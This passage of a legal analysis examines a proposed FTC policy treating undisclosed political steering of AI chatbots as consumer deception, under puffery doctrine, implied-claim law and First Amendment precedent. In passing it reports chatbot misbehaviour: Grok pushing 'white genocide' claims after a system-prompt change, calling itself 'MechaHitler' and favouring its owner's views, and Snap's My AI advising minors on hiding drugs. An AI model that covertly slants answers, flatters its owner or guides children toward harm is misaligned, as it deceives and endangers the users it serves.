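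But *FTC May Determine Whether Advertisements Containing Therapeutic Claims* (1965), a *Michigan Law Review* note on an earlier stage of the case, points out that the advertisements mostly repeated the book. The FTC complained that the advice would not produce the promised results, so it had to prove the book wrong to prove the advertisements false.

Szóka and colleagues accept *Rodale* as a rare case in which the FTC could act, because the claims were easy to disprove and concerned public health. They do not mention that in *Rodale Press v. Federal Trade Commission* (1968) a federal appeals court set aside the FTC's order because the agency had changed its theory of the case without giving Rodale fair notice, or that the FTC dismissed its complaint that December. The decision is therefore a weak precedent for anyone. In 1971 the agency announced that it would ordinarily not challenge advertisements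 for books that only quoted the contents or gave the author's opinion, as long as they made the source clear.

The problem arose again in *F.T.C. v. Agora Financial, LLC* (2020). Agora and its affiliates sold *The Doctor's Guide to Reversing Diabetes in 28 Days*, which the FTC alleged they aimed mainly at older people. The agency told the court that it wanted to regulate only the advertising, but it also asked the judge to consider whether competent scientific evidence supported the book's medical claims.

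The judge refused to do that. The defendants were selling a book and had no stake in any treatment it recommended, so she left the debate over its untested theories to medical professionals in the marketplace of ideas. But she found that two advertising statements were misrepresentations the FTC could act on. Agora had said its method had "nothing to do with changing your diet," although part of the method dealt only with diet. It had also said the method was scientifically proven to reverse diabetes in 28 days, without evidence that anyone had tested it. The FTC later settled with the company.

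*Agora* is probably the most useful precedent for both sides. The judge could check the claim about diet by reading the book, and the claim about proof by asking for a study, without deciding whether the method worked. A chatbot company could make the same two kinds of promises, for example that it gives its model no instructions about political topics, or that an outside laboratory has tested the model for slant. The FTC could enforce those promises without judging any answer.

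The judge refused to let the FTC assess a book's theory of diabetes, a subject on which there is a great deal of medical evidence, so a court seems unlikely to let the agency assess a chatbot's account of racial inequality. The FTC could answer that a book's author believes what he writes, while a developer that hides its instructions is deceiving people about where an answer came from. That is a good reason to examine the instructions, but it does not give the agency authority over the answer.

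### Slogans nobody can disprove

The FTC wrote in its 1983 Deception Statement that it generally would not pursue puffery, which is obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. Courts ask whether a claim is specific and measurable enough that someone could prove it false. A café can claim the best coffee in town because a customer's preference for another café's coffee does not prove the claim false.

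In *Prager University v. Google* (2020), a federal appeals court applied this idea to political fairness. PragerU, a conservative producer of short educational videos, sued YouTube for restricting access to some of them. It said YouTube had falsely advertised itself as open to all viewpoints, citing statements such as "everyone deserves to have a voice." The court rejected the claim because it considered these statements opinion or puffery, including "braggadocio" about YouTube's commitment to free speech.

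*Prager* was a private lawsuit under the Lanham Act, the federal statute that lets businesses sue over false advertising, so it does not bind the FTC in a case under Section 5. But the two laws treat puffery similarly, and PragerU's complaint resembled the FTC's. PragerU, a conservative speaker, said that a technology company that had described itself in lofty and neutral terms was secretly taking sides.

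By this standard, much of the marketing that the FTC quotes is puffery. For example, nobody could prove that OpenAI is not "working hard" on reliability. Sayyed classifies "Meet your thinking partner," "Like an expert in your pocket," and xAI's "truth-seeking AI companion" as puffery, and says the FTC has turned taglines into binding warranties. Szóka and colleagues call every AI company slogan they discuss puffery.

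They probably go too far. xAI also promises "unfiltered answers" from Grok, and "unfiltered" has a fairly definite meaning. If xAI had instructed Grok to leave out certain sources or conclusions, a reasonable user could call that promise false, and the instruction would prove it. "Accurate" is harder to classify because it means something when a user asks for the boiling point of ethanol but very little when she asks whether the New Deal was a success.

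Context can also make a vague word specific. Moriarty describes complaints by the attorneys general of Utah, Texas and Arkansas against Snap, the company behind Snapchat, which had described its chatbot, My AI, as safe and age-appropriate. The states said that My AI had told users how to hide alcohol and drugs from a parent. "Safe" could be puffery in an advertisement for adults, but a parent would take it as a promise that the chatbot would not give such advice.

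The FTC referred its own complaint about Snap to the Justice Department in January 2025, and Ferguson dissented. He wrote that the complaint's application of Section 5 was "in direct conflict with the guarantees of the First Amendment." The complaint is not public, so he may have been objecting to something the states did not allege. But if he thought the First Amendment protected My AI from a claim about its safety, he would have to explain why it does not also protect a chatbot from a claim about its politics.

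### What users expect

In addition to citing companies' slogans, the FTC argues that companies implicitly promise that their systems aim to produce the best output possible, and that users reasonably expect them to keep this promise. *Kraft v. FTC* (1992) also concerned an implied claim. Kraft had advertised that each of its cheese slices was made from five ounces of milk. Viewers could take this to mean that a slice contained as much calcium as five ounces of milk, although processing had removed some of the calcium. An appeals court let the FTC find that claim by looking at the advertisements, because the claim was reasonably clear on their face.

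Sayyed says that when an implied claim is less clear, the FTC needs outside evidence of how consumers understood it. The usual evidence is a copy test, in which researchers show people an advertisement and ask what they understood it to mean. In *ECM BioFilms v. FTC* (2017), a case about plastic sold as biodegradable, the agency relied on surveys of what consumers thought the word meant. The FTC has no comparable survey about chatbots and political neutrality.

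The FTC's proposal states that consumers accept AI outputs without further checking "over 90% of the time," and cites a Forbes article whose headline claims that 91 percent of users do not fact-check AI. The article was about *The AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026), a study of how people work with the company's chatbot, Claude. Anthropic analysed 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026, looking for 11 habits that it associates with skilled use. According to a chart in the study, the least common habit was "checks facts and claims that matter," which appeared in 8.7 percent of the conversations.

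The FTC appears to have subtracted 8.7 from 100, but the result doesn't mean what the agency says. Anthropic counted conversations, not people, so someone who checked one answer in ten would be counted mostly as not checking. It also saw only what users typed, so it would miss a student who looked up a date in a textbook or a programmer who ran Claude's code to see if it worked. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation and adds that its users were probably early adopters of AI and may not represent the public.

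Many conversations also contain no fact worth checking, such as a request for a friendlier version of an email to a landlord. In other respects, the study suggests that users were far from passive. They refined Claude's work instead of accepting its first response in 85.7 percent of conversations, pointed out that it might be missing context in 20.3 percent, and challenged its reasoning in 15.8 percent.

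Even a perfect measurement of fact-checking would not establish what the FTC needs to show. Sayyed accepts that the figure may show reliance, but says it does not show what people believe about how companies train their models. Szóka and colleagues suggest that users who don't check may be busy or lazy. Users may also decide that avoiding an occasional error is not worth the trouble of checking.

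Other research suggests that users do not take accuracy for granted. Anthropic interviewed more than 80,000 Claude users in 159 countries, and IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Anthropic Claude Users Reveal AI Hallucinations as their Top Concern* reports that they worried more about AI making things up than about losing their jobs to it. This does not fully answer the FTC, because a user can expect honest mistakes and still assume that nobody is slanting the answers on purpose. The FTC could test that assumption in a survey by showing people the companies' advertising and asking whether they think the developer trained the chatbot to favour any political position.

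The FTC would probably need a separate survey for each company. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF note that the FTC quotes xAI selling Grok as unfiltered and Anthropic selling Claude as safe, accurate and secure. The groups say customers choose between the products partly because of such differences. Evidence of what Grok's users expect would therefore be of little use in showing what Claude's users expect.

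The breadth of the implied promise also makes it hard to withdraw. A company can normally stop making a false claim, but the FTC derives this promise partly from what it calls the "inherent value proposition" of AI systems as tools for solving problems, so a developer that deleted every slogan from its website would still make the promise by selling a chatbot. It would then have to build the model the FTC's way or publish a disclaimer, which the three groups call "a design mandate over expressive output."

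Moriarty sees a precedent against this in *International Harvester* (1984). The company had sold tractors that could spray hot fuel at the driver, and the FTC's staff argued that offering a tractor for sale implied that it was reasonably safe. The commissioners rejected that deception theory, saying they could not accept it "without expanding that concept virtually without limits." They instead held the company liable for unfairness because the fuel had badly burned people, whereas the 2026 proposal relies on deception alone.

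A company's promise of neutrality may also be involuntary. Under a federal purchasing rule proposed in June 2026, AI companies that want government contracts would have to commit to providing a "neutral, nonpartisan tool." Szóka and colleagues argue that the FTC could not presume that such a statement matters to consumers, because the company would not have chosen to make it.

### The missing baseline

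When the FTC writes of "suppression" and "distortion," it implies that a model would give accurate answers if its developer left it alone. The critics say no such model exists. After initial training, a model reproduces patterns in its training text, which includes encyclopedias, conspiracy theories and jokes. ZwillGen says developers have to build accuracy into the model, using the same tools the FTC calls steering.

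The law firm gives an example of how such choices affect even answers about plain facts. Researchers found that a model could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but often failed when they asked who her son was. A developer has to decide when an unsure model should guess and when it should admit that it does not know, and neither setting is the natural one. More guessing gives users more answers and more errors.

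Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think accuracy has a clear meaning for some AI systems. A program that looks for tumours in scans is accurate if its findings match the biopsies. The meaning is less clear for a program that rates job applicants, and the groups say it becomes incoherent when applied to a chatbot's behaviour as a whole. A chatbot's individual statements can be true or false, but its answers also involve choices about what to mention first, how much space to give each side and what to leave out.

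ZwillGen tested one such question by asking three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All three named Martin Luther King Jr. and Franklin Roosevelt. ChatGPT added Albert Einstein, and Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford. An official would have no way to determine which list was inaccurate.

Developers cannot solve the problem by asking a fair sample of the public to rate the answers. The three groups quote David Rozado and Philip Tetlock, who wrote in *Assessing Political Bias in AI Systems* (2026) that even raters from a broad cross-section of society would probably pass on the assumptions of their own time and place. A representative panel of Americans in 1950 would have approved of some answers about race or homosexuality that few people would defend now.

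These arguments are strong against the FTC's claim that steering makes a model depart from the truth, but they do not rule out every comparison. A developer can run the same thousand questions with and without an instruction in the system prompt and record how the answers change. If the answers are much more favourable to one party with the instruction, the instruction caused the shift. The experiment would not show which answers were closer to the truth, but the FTC would not need to know that if the company had promised to give no such instruction.

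### Measuring slant

Developers have tried to measure political slant without deciding which political views are right. In October 2025 OpenAI published a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics, phrased from a range of political positions. A second model graded the answers for five faults, such as presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own or covering only one side. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 percent less bias than their predecessors. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses in actual use showed any sign of bias. That figure is low partly because most people are not asking about politics.

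Anthropic released a different test the next month. It wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts that made the same request from opposing sides, such as one asking why the Democratic approach to health care is better and one asking why the Republican approach is. A model then graded whether the model being tested had answered both prompts equally thoroughly and willingly. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed 95 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 percent for Grok 4, 89 percent for GPT-5 and 66 percent for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic was testing its own model against its competitors', and developers have since released newer models.

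In a May 2025 study by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, about 10,000 Americans judged answers that 24 models had given to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, they saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Both Democrats and Republicans saw this lean, though Republicans thought it was stronger. People saw less of it when the researchers told the models to be neutral.

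This research supports the FTC's case better than anything the agency cites about slant. It suggests that people in both parties can notice political lean in the answers, and that instructions can change it. But none of the three tests measures accuracy. OpenAI compared its models with its own definition of good behaviour, Anthropic checked whether models treated two sides alike, and Westwood and his co-authors recorded readers' impressions of the answers.

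Treating two sides alike can make an answer less accurate. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF mention a World Health Organization (WHO) committee that reviewed 31 studies and five meta-analyses and concluded that vaccines do not cause autism. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) now describes that conclusion as "not an evidence-based claim." A chatbot that gave both positions equal space would do well on a test of even-handedness, but most scientists would call its answer misleading. To say which answer was accurate, the FTC would have to side with either the WHO or the CDC, another federal agency.

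The three groups also warn that tests of AI models are often unreliable. They quote a review of such tests that found weaknesses in nearly every paper, including missing or disputed definitions, so they would not want the government to require a test of slant today. But they think tests can be useful as evidence for claims that developers choose to make. ZwillGen also thinks the FTC should proceed this way.

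### Three invented cases

Suppose an independent laboratory scores a chatbot at 62 percent for political even-handedness, and the developer's marketing department changes the number to 95 percent in an advertisement. The FTC could win this case with only the advertisement and the laboratory's report. The advertised score is as specific as the false accuracy figures in the FTC's earlier AI cases, and the company published it to sell subscriptions.

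Arguing that the test was badly designed and that its chatbot is balanced would not help the company, because it advertised a test result. The case becomes harder if the company says only that its chatbot is "the most balanced on the market." The FTC would then have to choose a test, and in doing so decide what balance means.

In the second case, a user asks a chatbot where to keep her emergency savings. It recommends an account at a bank that secretly paid the developer for the recommendation. The FTC does not need to know whether the account is good. The payment is in the company's books, the answer promotes a commercial transaction, and a reasonable saver would want to know about the payment.

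Suppose instead that an advocacy group pays, and the chatbot recommends voting for a school funding measure. The payment is just as well hidden and just as easy to prove, but the answer is now political speech, which receives the strongest First Amendment protection. If the developer had told customers that nobody pays to influence its chatbot, the FTC could still act on that false statement, much as Illinois did against the fundraisers. Without such a statement, the FTC would have to rely on the implied promise, and a court might well say that disclosure of political spending is a matter for election law.

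The third case, the slanted answer about the minimum wage, is the one the FTC cares about most. The developer has told its raters to prefer answers that play down job losses, though economists have argued for decades over whether raising the minimum wage causes them. In 1994 David Card and Alan Krueger found no job losses in New Jersey's fast-food restaurants after the state raised its minimum wage. David Neumark and William Wascher later used payroll records to argue that jobs had declined.

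If the developer had advertised that it never tells raters which side of an economic debate to prefer, its guidelines would prove the claim false, and the FTC would not need to mention the economists in its complaint. But if the developer had promised only accurate answers, it could say that the chatbot used to exaggerate job losses because its training data contained so many opinion columns predicting them, and that the guidelines corrected the error. To prove that the company had made its product worse, the FTC would have to show that the original answers were closer to the truth, which would require taking a side in the economists' argument.

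Most of the marketing in the proposal resembles this second promise, as does the implied promise of the "best output possible" that the FTC attributes to the whole industry. The agency could avoid judging the economics if it found an internal message in which an employee admitted that the new answers were less accurate but better for the cause. That message would be evidence that the company knowingly sold a worse product as a better one. But a developer that sincerely believed its slanted answers were accurate would leave no such message.

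## Whether the proposal targets one political viewpoint

A left-leaning developer might secretly train its chatbot to play down job losses from a higher minimum wage, and a right-leaning one might train its chatbot to exaggerate them. Most objectors doubt that the FTC would pursue both companies. If they are right, the proposal has a flaw that better evidence about either chatbot would not fix, because courts almost never allow the government to punish only one side's opinions.

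### The FTC's examples

In the FTC example that critics quote most often, a company secretly trains its model to distort answers to factual questions. Steptoe quotes the FTC's suggestion that the company might do this to correct what it "believes are 'historical injustices' in the facts." The FTC also warns that a company might set aside accuracy for "so-called 'equity.'" Sayyed adds the FTC's references to disparate impact and "left-wing ideology," and observes that all the examples point in the same political direction.

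Some of these references are weaker evidence than others. The phrase about left-wing ideology, as Jindia and colleagues quote it, describes what the FTC thinks states force companies to insert. The FTC made the same complaint in its press release, saying Colorado's law seemed to advance "the state's ideological objectives." An agency can object to a state's orders without objecting to a company's opinions. But the FTC also gives "historical injustices" and "equity" as examples of what a private developer might want, and it offers no conservative equivalent.

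Agencies often illustrate guidance with the problem that prompted it, and this usually isn't a sign of bias. When the guidance covers political speech, though, companies can infer from the examples which opinions are risky. A developer has reason to worry about the FTC's proposal if its model dwells on the effects of slavery, but not if the model skips over them. Jindia and colleagues say the FTC never explains how telling a customer about slavery would steer her away from what she wanted. The FTC could fairly reply that it wrote about distorting facts, not about teaching history.

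### Where "historical injustices" came from

The FTC supports its claim about historical injustices with a Fox News article, *Anthropic's moral compass architect suggested AI overcorrection could address historical injustices*, cited in footnote 41. Sayyed describes the article as a single secondary account of an employee's remarks and calls it the central factual basis for the idea that companies are secretly training models to distort facts. The article supports that idea even less than he suggests. It describes a 2023 research paper with 49 authors, including Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, and reports no new remarks.

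In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested whether models would give less biased answers if asked to. In one experiment, they asked the models whether a student should be admitted to a law school class and changed only the student's race. With no special instruction, their largest model discriminated against Black students by 3 percent. When told not to rely on race and to think through how to comply, it discriminated in favour of Black students by 7 percent.

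The paper described this result as over-correction and said it "may be desirable in certain contexts," such as decisions meant to correct for historical injustices, if local law allowed it. Fox News also quotes a footnote saying that some people might consider discrimination in favour of Black students morally justified.

The FTC treats a remark about decisions as a remark about facts. The researchers did not ask the model any questions about history, and they published the instructions they gave it. They also reported that the model treated the two groups equally after a moderate amount of post-training. Fox News wrongly says the experiment compared two differently trained models, when it compared the same model under different instructions. The paper is not evidence that anyone secretly distorted a chatbot's answers, though a university that bought admissions software might well want to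 know if the developer had built in a preference for one group.

In another experiment, closer to the FTC's concern, Ganguli and colleagues had models choose pronouns for people in various jobs. Without instructions, the choices partly followed the real share of women in each occupation. The largest models stopped following these statistics when asked to avoid stereotypes, and followed them almost perfectly when asked to match them. The researchers said it was unclear which behaviour was better. An instruction to be fair can therefore move a model's output away from the statistics.

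But asking a model to avoid bias can also make it more accurate. In the third experiment, a typical question described a grandson and grandfather trying to book an Uber and asked which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The question did not include that information, so a model that answered "the grandfather" was relying on a stereotype and was wrong. Asking the largest model to avoid bias and to reason about how to do so reduced its bias score on such questions by 84 percent. On these questions, the equitable answer was also the accurate one, although the FTC treats equity and accuracy as competing goals.

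### The order on "woke AI" and the government as a buyer

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF also point to the proposal's origins. They say the proposal refers to Executive Order 14319, the July 2025 order on government purchases, and that the later order requiring the FTC to act builds on it. Executive Order 14319 is titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government." According to the three groups, it lists ideas it treats as objectionable, including "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism."

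The list is good evidence of which ideas the administration dislikes, but weaker evidence about the FTC's legal test, because it comes from the purchasing order and the FTC did not make those ideas part of its definition of deception. The groups also point out that the purchasing order urged caution about federal regulation of how privately sold models work. They say the FTC now appears to be regulating how those models work.

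The government has much more freedom when it buys a chatbot than when it regulates one. If the Department of Veterans Affairs wants a system to explain pension rules, it can ask for one that does not lecture veterans about politics. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF accept that the order may well be lawful for models the government buys. The neutrality clause proposed for government contracts in June 2026 could rest on the same power.

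The government's power to attach conditions to its spending has limits. Congress had refused AIDS funding to groups that would not adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck down that condition in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) because it reached beyond the funded programme and dictated what the groups themselves had to profess. By that reasoning, an agency could specify how the chatbot it buys should answer, but a clause that made the supplier change the version it sells to everyone else would be vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge.

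The government also cannot use contracts to punish opinions. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a rubbish hauler in Kansas said the county had ended his contract because he criticised its commissioners. The Court held that the First Amendment protects independent contractors from that kind of retaliation.

The FTC cannot rely on the government's freedom to choose what it buys, since it would be regulating chatbots sold to the public. A developer that objects to the purchasing clause can give up federal contracts and keep its other customers, but it has no similar way to avoid Section 5 of the FTC Act.

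### Grok and Anthropic

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF expect the FTC to choose its targets by their politics, and their main example is Grok. In May 2025, according to news reports they cite, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In July it called itself "MechaHitler." In November it told users that Elon Musk, xAI's founder, was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Jindia and colleagues add that Grok tends to favour Musk's opinions, citing an Associated Press report that it searched for his views before answering questions.

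The South African episode closely fits the FTC's theory. xAI said at the time that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. A company selling a "truth-seeking" chatbot had thus given its users politically steered answers, although it could argue that it never chose to. The FTC's source for the idea of hidden political steering, however, was an article about three-year-old research by Anthropic.

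Other parts of the comparison are less convincing. The three groups note that the Defense Department awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million shortly after the "MechaHitler" episode, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received contracts with the same ceiling that summer. The groups also say that the administration has never investigated xAI. The FTC did order xAI and six other companies in September 2025 to provide information about companion chatbots and children, but this was a general study that did not concern political slant.

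Officials have attacked Anthropic in political terms. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports that Trump's AI adviser publicly accused the company of producing "woke AI." When Anthropic publicised its models' even-handedness scores in November 2025, Roytburg (2025) noted in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating* that the administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI." In February 2026 Trump called Anthropic "A RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY," in a post that Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF quote, and ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Defense Department then labelled the company a supply chain risk.

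According to Fox News, that quarrel was also about restrictions on using Anthropic's technology in lethal operations, and a federal judge blocked the administration from banning the company from the department. xAI had no comparable dispute, so the difference in treatment may not be entirely political. The three groups attribute only part of the feud to Anthropic's perceived politics. The actions they describe came from the White House and the Pentagon, not the FTC.

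The comparison is therefore a prediction about what the FTC would do. It would be much stronger evidence of viewpoint targeting if the agency brought its first hidden-steering case against Anthropic and took no action against xAI for similar conduct.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF predict that the FTC will show similar favouritism among states. Thirty states, many of them conservative, have passed laws on AI-generated fakes in elections, which might also lead companies to alter what their systems produce. The groups doubt that the FTC will pursue Texas or Florida over these laws the way it has pursued Colorado. The comparison is imperfect because laws about publishing a fake video may require nothing of the developer of the software used to make it. But if a state did make developers block certain political images, the FTC's argument about altered outputs would apply to that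 law too.

### How courts recognise viewpoint discrimination

In *Rosenberger*, the case about the Christian student publication, the university's rule excluded publications promoting any belief about a deity, so it would have excluded an atheist magazine too. The Supreme Court did not think this made the rule neutral. It reasoned that a debate can have more than two sides and silencing several of them is no better than silencing one.

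The reasoning in *Rosenberger* is bad for the FTC if "ideological objectives" means a class of opinions that developers may not build into their models. Punishing the developers of socialist and libertarian chatbots alike would still favour developers whose opinions the agency considered common sense. The case is less of a problem if the FTC punishes only false descriptions of models, because the university had not accused the students of lying about their magazine.

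In *Moody*, Texas defended its law by saying that social media feeds were skewed against conservatives. The Court answered that government may not "un-bias" private expression it considers biased, and must leave such judgments to speakers and their audiences. Sayyed relies on this principle when he warns about the FTC's one-sided examples, and he adds that the agency condemns states' attempts at such rebalancing.

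The FTC can distinguish its case from Texas's by saying that it wants to hold companies to their advertising, while Texas wanted to change what platforms carried. That distinction depends on the company having actually made a promise. If the agency infers a promise of neutrality from the mere sale of a chatbot and enforces it only against progressive answers, it will be doing much the same thing Texas tried to do. The government has other ways to protect the variety of opinion. Szóka and colleagues note that the *Moody* majority specifically mentioned competition law, which the government can use to keep a few companies from controlling a market without telling any of them what to say.

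In *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided in March 2026, the Supreme Court applied the rule against viewpoint discrimination to private conversations. Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado who treats clients by talking with them. State law forbade counsellors like her to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but it let them support a minor through a gender transition. The lower courts upheld the law under a lenient test because they considered it a regulation of medical treatment. The Supreme Court held that, as applied to talk therapy, the law regulated speech according to viewpoint and had to face much more rigorous scrutiny.

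*Chiles* makes it harder for the FTC to argue that consumer protection law is exempt from ordinary First Amendment rules. Colorado had an interest in protecting patients and the authority to license counsellors, but neither allowed it to favour one side of a conversation about gender. A chatbot's answer about gender also reaches one person in private, often someone seeking advice. If a federal penalty depended on which side the answer took, *Chiles* would be a strong precedent against it.

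But Chiles did not hide her approach from her clients, so the Court did not have to consider a counsellor who advertised neutral therapy and secretly provided something else. The decision also distinguished speech from conduct such as physical medical treatment and the sale of contraband, and the ACLU uses that distinction to defend laws against discrimination in hiring and housing.

The FTC's strongest defence is that the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), which Jindia and colleagues cite, shows why the FTC could still lose if it restricts such advertising selectively. St Paul had prosecuted a teenager, accused of burning a cross on a Black family's lawn, under an ordinance against symbols that provoke anger over race, religion or gender. The state courts had limited the ordinance to "fighting words," which the First Amendment does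 not protect. The Supreme Court still struck it down because it banned only fighting words on particular subjects.

The Court explained that a state may regulate price advertising in one industry because fraud is more common there, but may not ban only advertisements that demean men. Likewise, the FTC could focus on AI companies if they mislead customers unusually often, but it could not focus only on those whose misleading outputs favor progressive views.

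A court might also consider why the FTC acted. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF cite *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), in which police supervisors demoted a detective because they thought he was supporting the mayor's opponent. He had only been picking up a campaign sign for his mother, but the Supreme Court let him sue because his supervisors had acted on their mistaken belief. But in *O'Brien*, the draft card case, the Court refused to strike down a statute over lawmakers' alleged bad motives. An FTC case against a single company would look more like the detective's demotion than the statute in *O'Brien*. The order's list of ideas and Trump's posts would probably matter most if that company were Anthropic.

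### A rule without a political side

The FTC's best reply is that its rule applies to every developer. The agency asks companies to disclose any design that, in Reed Smith's summary, puts certain objectives ahead of what users request and expect. It does not say that those objectives must be progressive. *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (Techdirt, 2026) accuses the agency of planning to punish answers that Trump's supporters dislike. Yet the passage it reprints from the proposal's introduction refers only to "undisclosed ideological objectives," without saying whose. In footnote 37, which Szóka and colleagues consider the most unconstitutional part of the document, the FTC objects to making a system put "a singular ideological objective" above everything else, a description that would also cover a conservative objective.

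Under the FTC's rule, a developer deceives its customers if it trains its chatbot to exaggerate job losses and advertises it as having no agenda. The same is true of a developer that makes that claim but trains its chatbot to play the losses down. Neither could defend itself by claiming good intentions, because the FTC says a company's motive is irrelevant. On Moriarty's reading, either could avoid liability by clearly disclosing its slant.

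The theory also applies outside politics. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law notes that AI systems often recommend what is already popular or give answers designed to keep people using the service. If a developer secretly trained a chatbot to prolong conversations, its users would have the same complaint as users who received slanted answers. The FTC's proposal would cover that developer, although the proposal's examples are mostly about ideology.

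Sayyed's objection to the exemptions for cybersecurity limits and refusals also casts doubt on this claim of neutrality. If deception depends on what users expect, the FTC needs evidence that they expect an undisclosed safety rule but not an undisclosed commitment to equity. It has provided none and instead sorted objectives into acceptable and suspect ones.

This objection to the FTC's reasoning is sound, but it does not prove political bias. A refusal to write malicious software helps neither party, and a conservative developer could use the exemption as easily as a progressive one. The exemptions are more troubling when read with the examples, because a company might describe a rule against racial stereotypes as a safety measure while the FTC calls it ideology. The agency has given no test for deciding which it is.

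Sayyed would treat an undisclosed objective as deceptive only if evidence shows that consumers expected something else and that the difference mattered to them, "whatever the objective's content." A neutral rewrite could drop the word "ideological" from the test and say that a company may violate Section 5 if it trains its model toward any political position while telling customers it does not. It would treat safety rules the same way, exempting them only where consumers already expect them.

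The FTC could then use paired examples, such as one company that hides an instruction to emphasise racial discrimination and another that hides an instruction to minimise it. It could also add an example of a chatbot that secretly favours its owner's opinions, which would cover the kind of conduct critics allege at xAI. The FTC should also remove footnote 41 or correct it to reflect what the cited research found.

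Such a rewrite would answer most of the objection to the text, but it could not guarantee fair enforcement. A commission can write a balanced rule and still investigate only its political opponents. Companies would then have to show a court that the FTC had ignored similar conduct by others. That is usually difficult, because an agency can say it has limited staff and chose the most serious cases.

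### The same power in other hands

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF warn that a later commission could call a model's treatment of climate science, vaccine safety or American history a "suppression of accuracy," and say they would oppose that too. For example, a commission appointed by a Democratic president might decide that users expect the scientific consensus on climate change. If a developer had trained its chatbot to give sceptics equal space, the commission could then accuse it of hiding an ideological objective. The developer would reply that it was being fair to both sides, and the FTC would have to decide whether giving both sides equal space was a distortion.

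AI companies might face opposite accusations over vaccines within a few years. If one company trains its model to say firmly that vaccines do not cause autism, the present FTC could cite the CDC's current position to call that answer slanted. A later FTC could cite the World Health Organization in a case against a competitor that had followed the CDC. Techdirt reports that a former FTC lawyer sarcastically asked the agency to publish a quarterly "schedule of values" so that companies could keep up.

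The three groups also argue that the current administration cannot be trusted to judge even settled facts. They note that the White House has accused Chris Krebs, a former cybersecurity official, of falsely denying that the 2020 election was "rigged and stolen." Jay Clayton, Trump's nominee for director of national intelligence, would not answer when a senator asked him who had won that election. An FTC official assessing a chatbot's account of the election would face the same political pressure.

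Purnell and Thierer, who share the administration's dislike of state AI laws, also expect future administrations to use the power to promote their own viewpoints. They add that the Trump administration would find it harder to keep criticising European governments for making American companies police hate speech while a US agency was policing chatbots for ideology.

If the FTC adopts the proposal, a later Democratic commission could quote the Republican commission's reasoning about user expectations and hidden objectives, changing only the examples. Withdrawing the proposal would not remove this danger, because Section 5 would still be law and a future commission could develop the same theory on its own. The argument about later administrations also does not prove that the FTC is discriminating now.

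## Whether a disclosure would solve the problem or compel speech

A company could comply with the FTC's proposal without changing its chatbot's answers. It could keep training the model to play down or exaggerate job losses from a higher minimum wage if it disclosed this to users clearly, prominently and persistently. BCLP reads the proposal this way, as emphasising disclosure rather than prohibiting steering outright.

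Disclosure is the proposal's best defense against the charge of censorship. Readers would get the same answer and also learn what shaped it, whereas a censor would keep something from them. Courts have treated disclosure as the milder remedy even for political speech. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on corporate spending on election advertisements, but eight of the nine justices upheld a rule requiring the advertisements to identify who was responsible for them.

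The objectors say the disclosure the FTC wants is different from a plain fact such as a sponsor's name. According to the FTC summary that Compliance Alliance reposted, a company would have to make clear that it is "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested" or would expect. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF call this "a profession of belief," because the company would announce that it had put ideology ahead of accuracy.

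A required notice could make a developer say something it considers false. This would happen if the developer had told its raters to play down job losses in order to correct an error.

### Whether the FTC would be compelling anyone

The FTC can reply that it is not ordering anyone to speak. Deception law often exposes sellers to liability for what they leave out. A shop that sells refurbished phones has to say so because buyers would otherwise assume the phones are new, and few people would call that compelled speech.

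Washington Legal Foundation answers that the FTC cannot make unconstitutional enforcement lawful by offering an alternative that is itself compelled speech. The Supreme Court considered a similar offer in *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), which the three groups cite. California gave veterans a property tax exemption only if they signed a declaration that they did not advocate overthrowing the government. The Court ruled for the veterans because California had made them prove that their speech was lawful, and people who carry that burden tend to avoid saying things they have a right to say.

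*Speiser* is a weaker fit for a developer that advertises its chatbot as free of political instructions, because that developer can avoid the notice by dropping the claim. A developer that merely sells a chatbot is much closer to the veterans' position, because the FTC finds the promise in the product itself and the developer cannot drop it.

Even when the government can punish a lie, it cannot always require a disclosure. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), North Carolina required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of past collections had reached the charities. The figures were accurate, but the Court struck down the requirement because an appeal for donations is fully protected speech and the state was dictating part of it. The Court suggested that the state publish the figures itself. Fifteen years later, in the Illinois case about the veterans'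 charity, the Court let the state sue fundraisers for allegedly lying about the share of donations that went to charity. By analogy, the FTC could sue a developer that lied about its instructions even if the agency could not make every developer attach a political statement to its answers.

### What courts have let governments require

In *Zauderer*, which concerned a lawyer required to mention court costs, the Supreme Court set a lenient test for disclosures in advertising. The government may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it sells if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception. It may not impose a disclosure that is unjustified or unduly burdensome.

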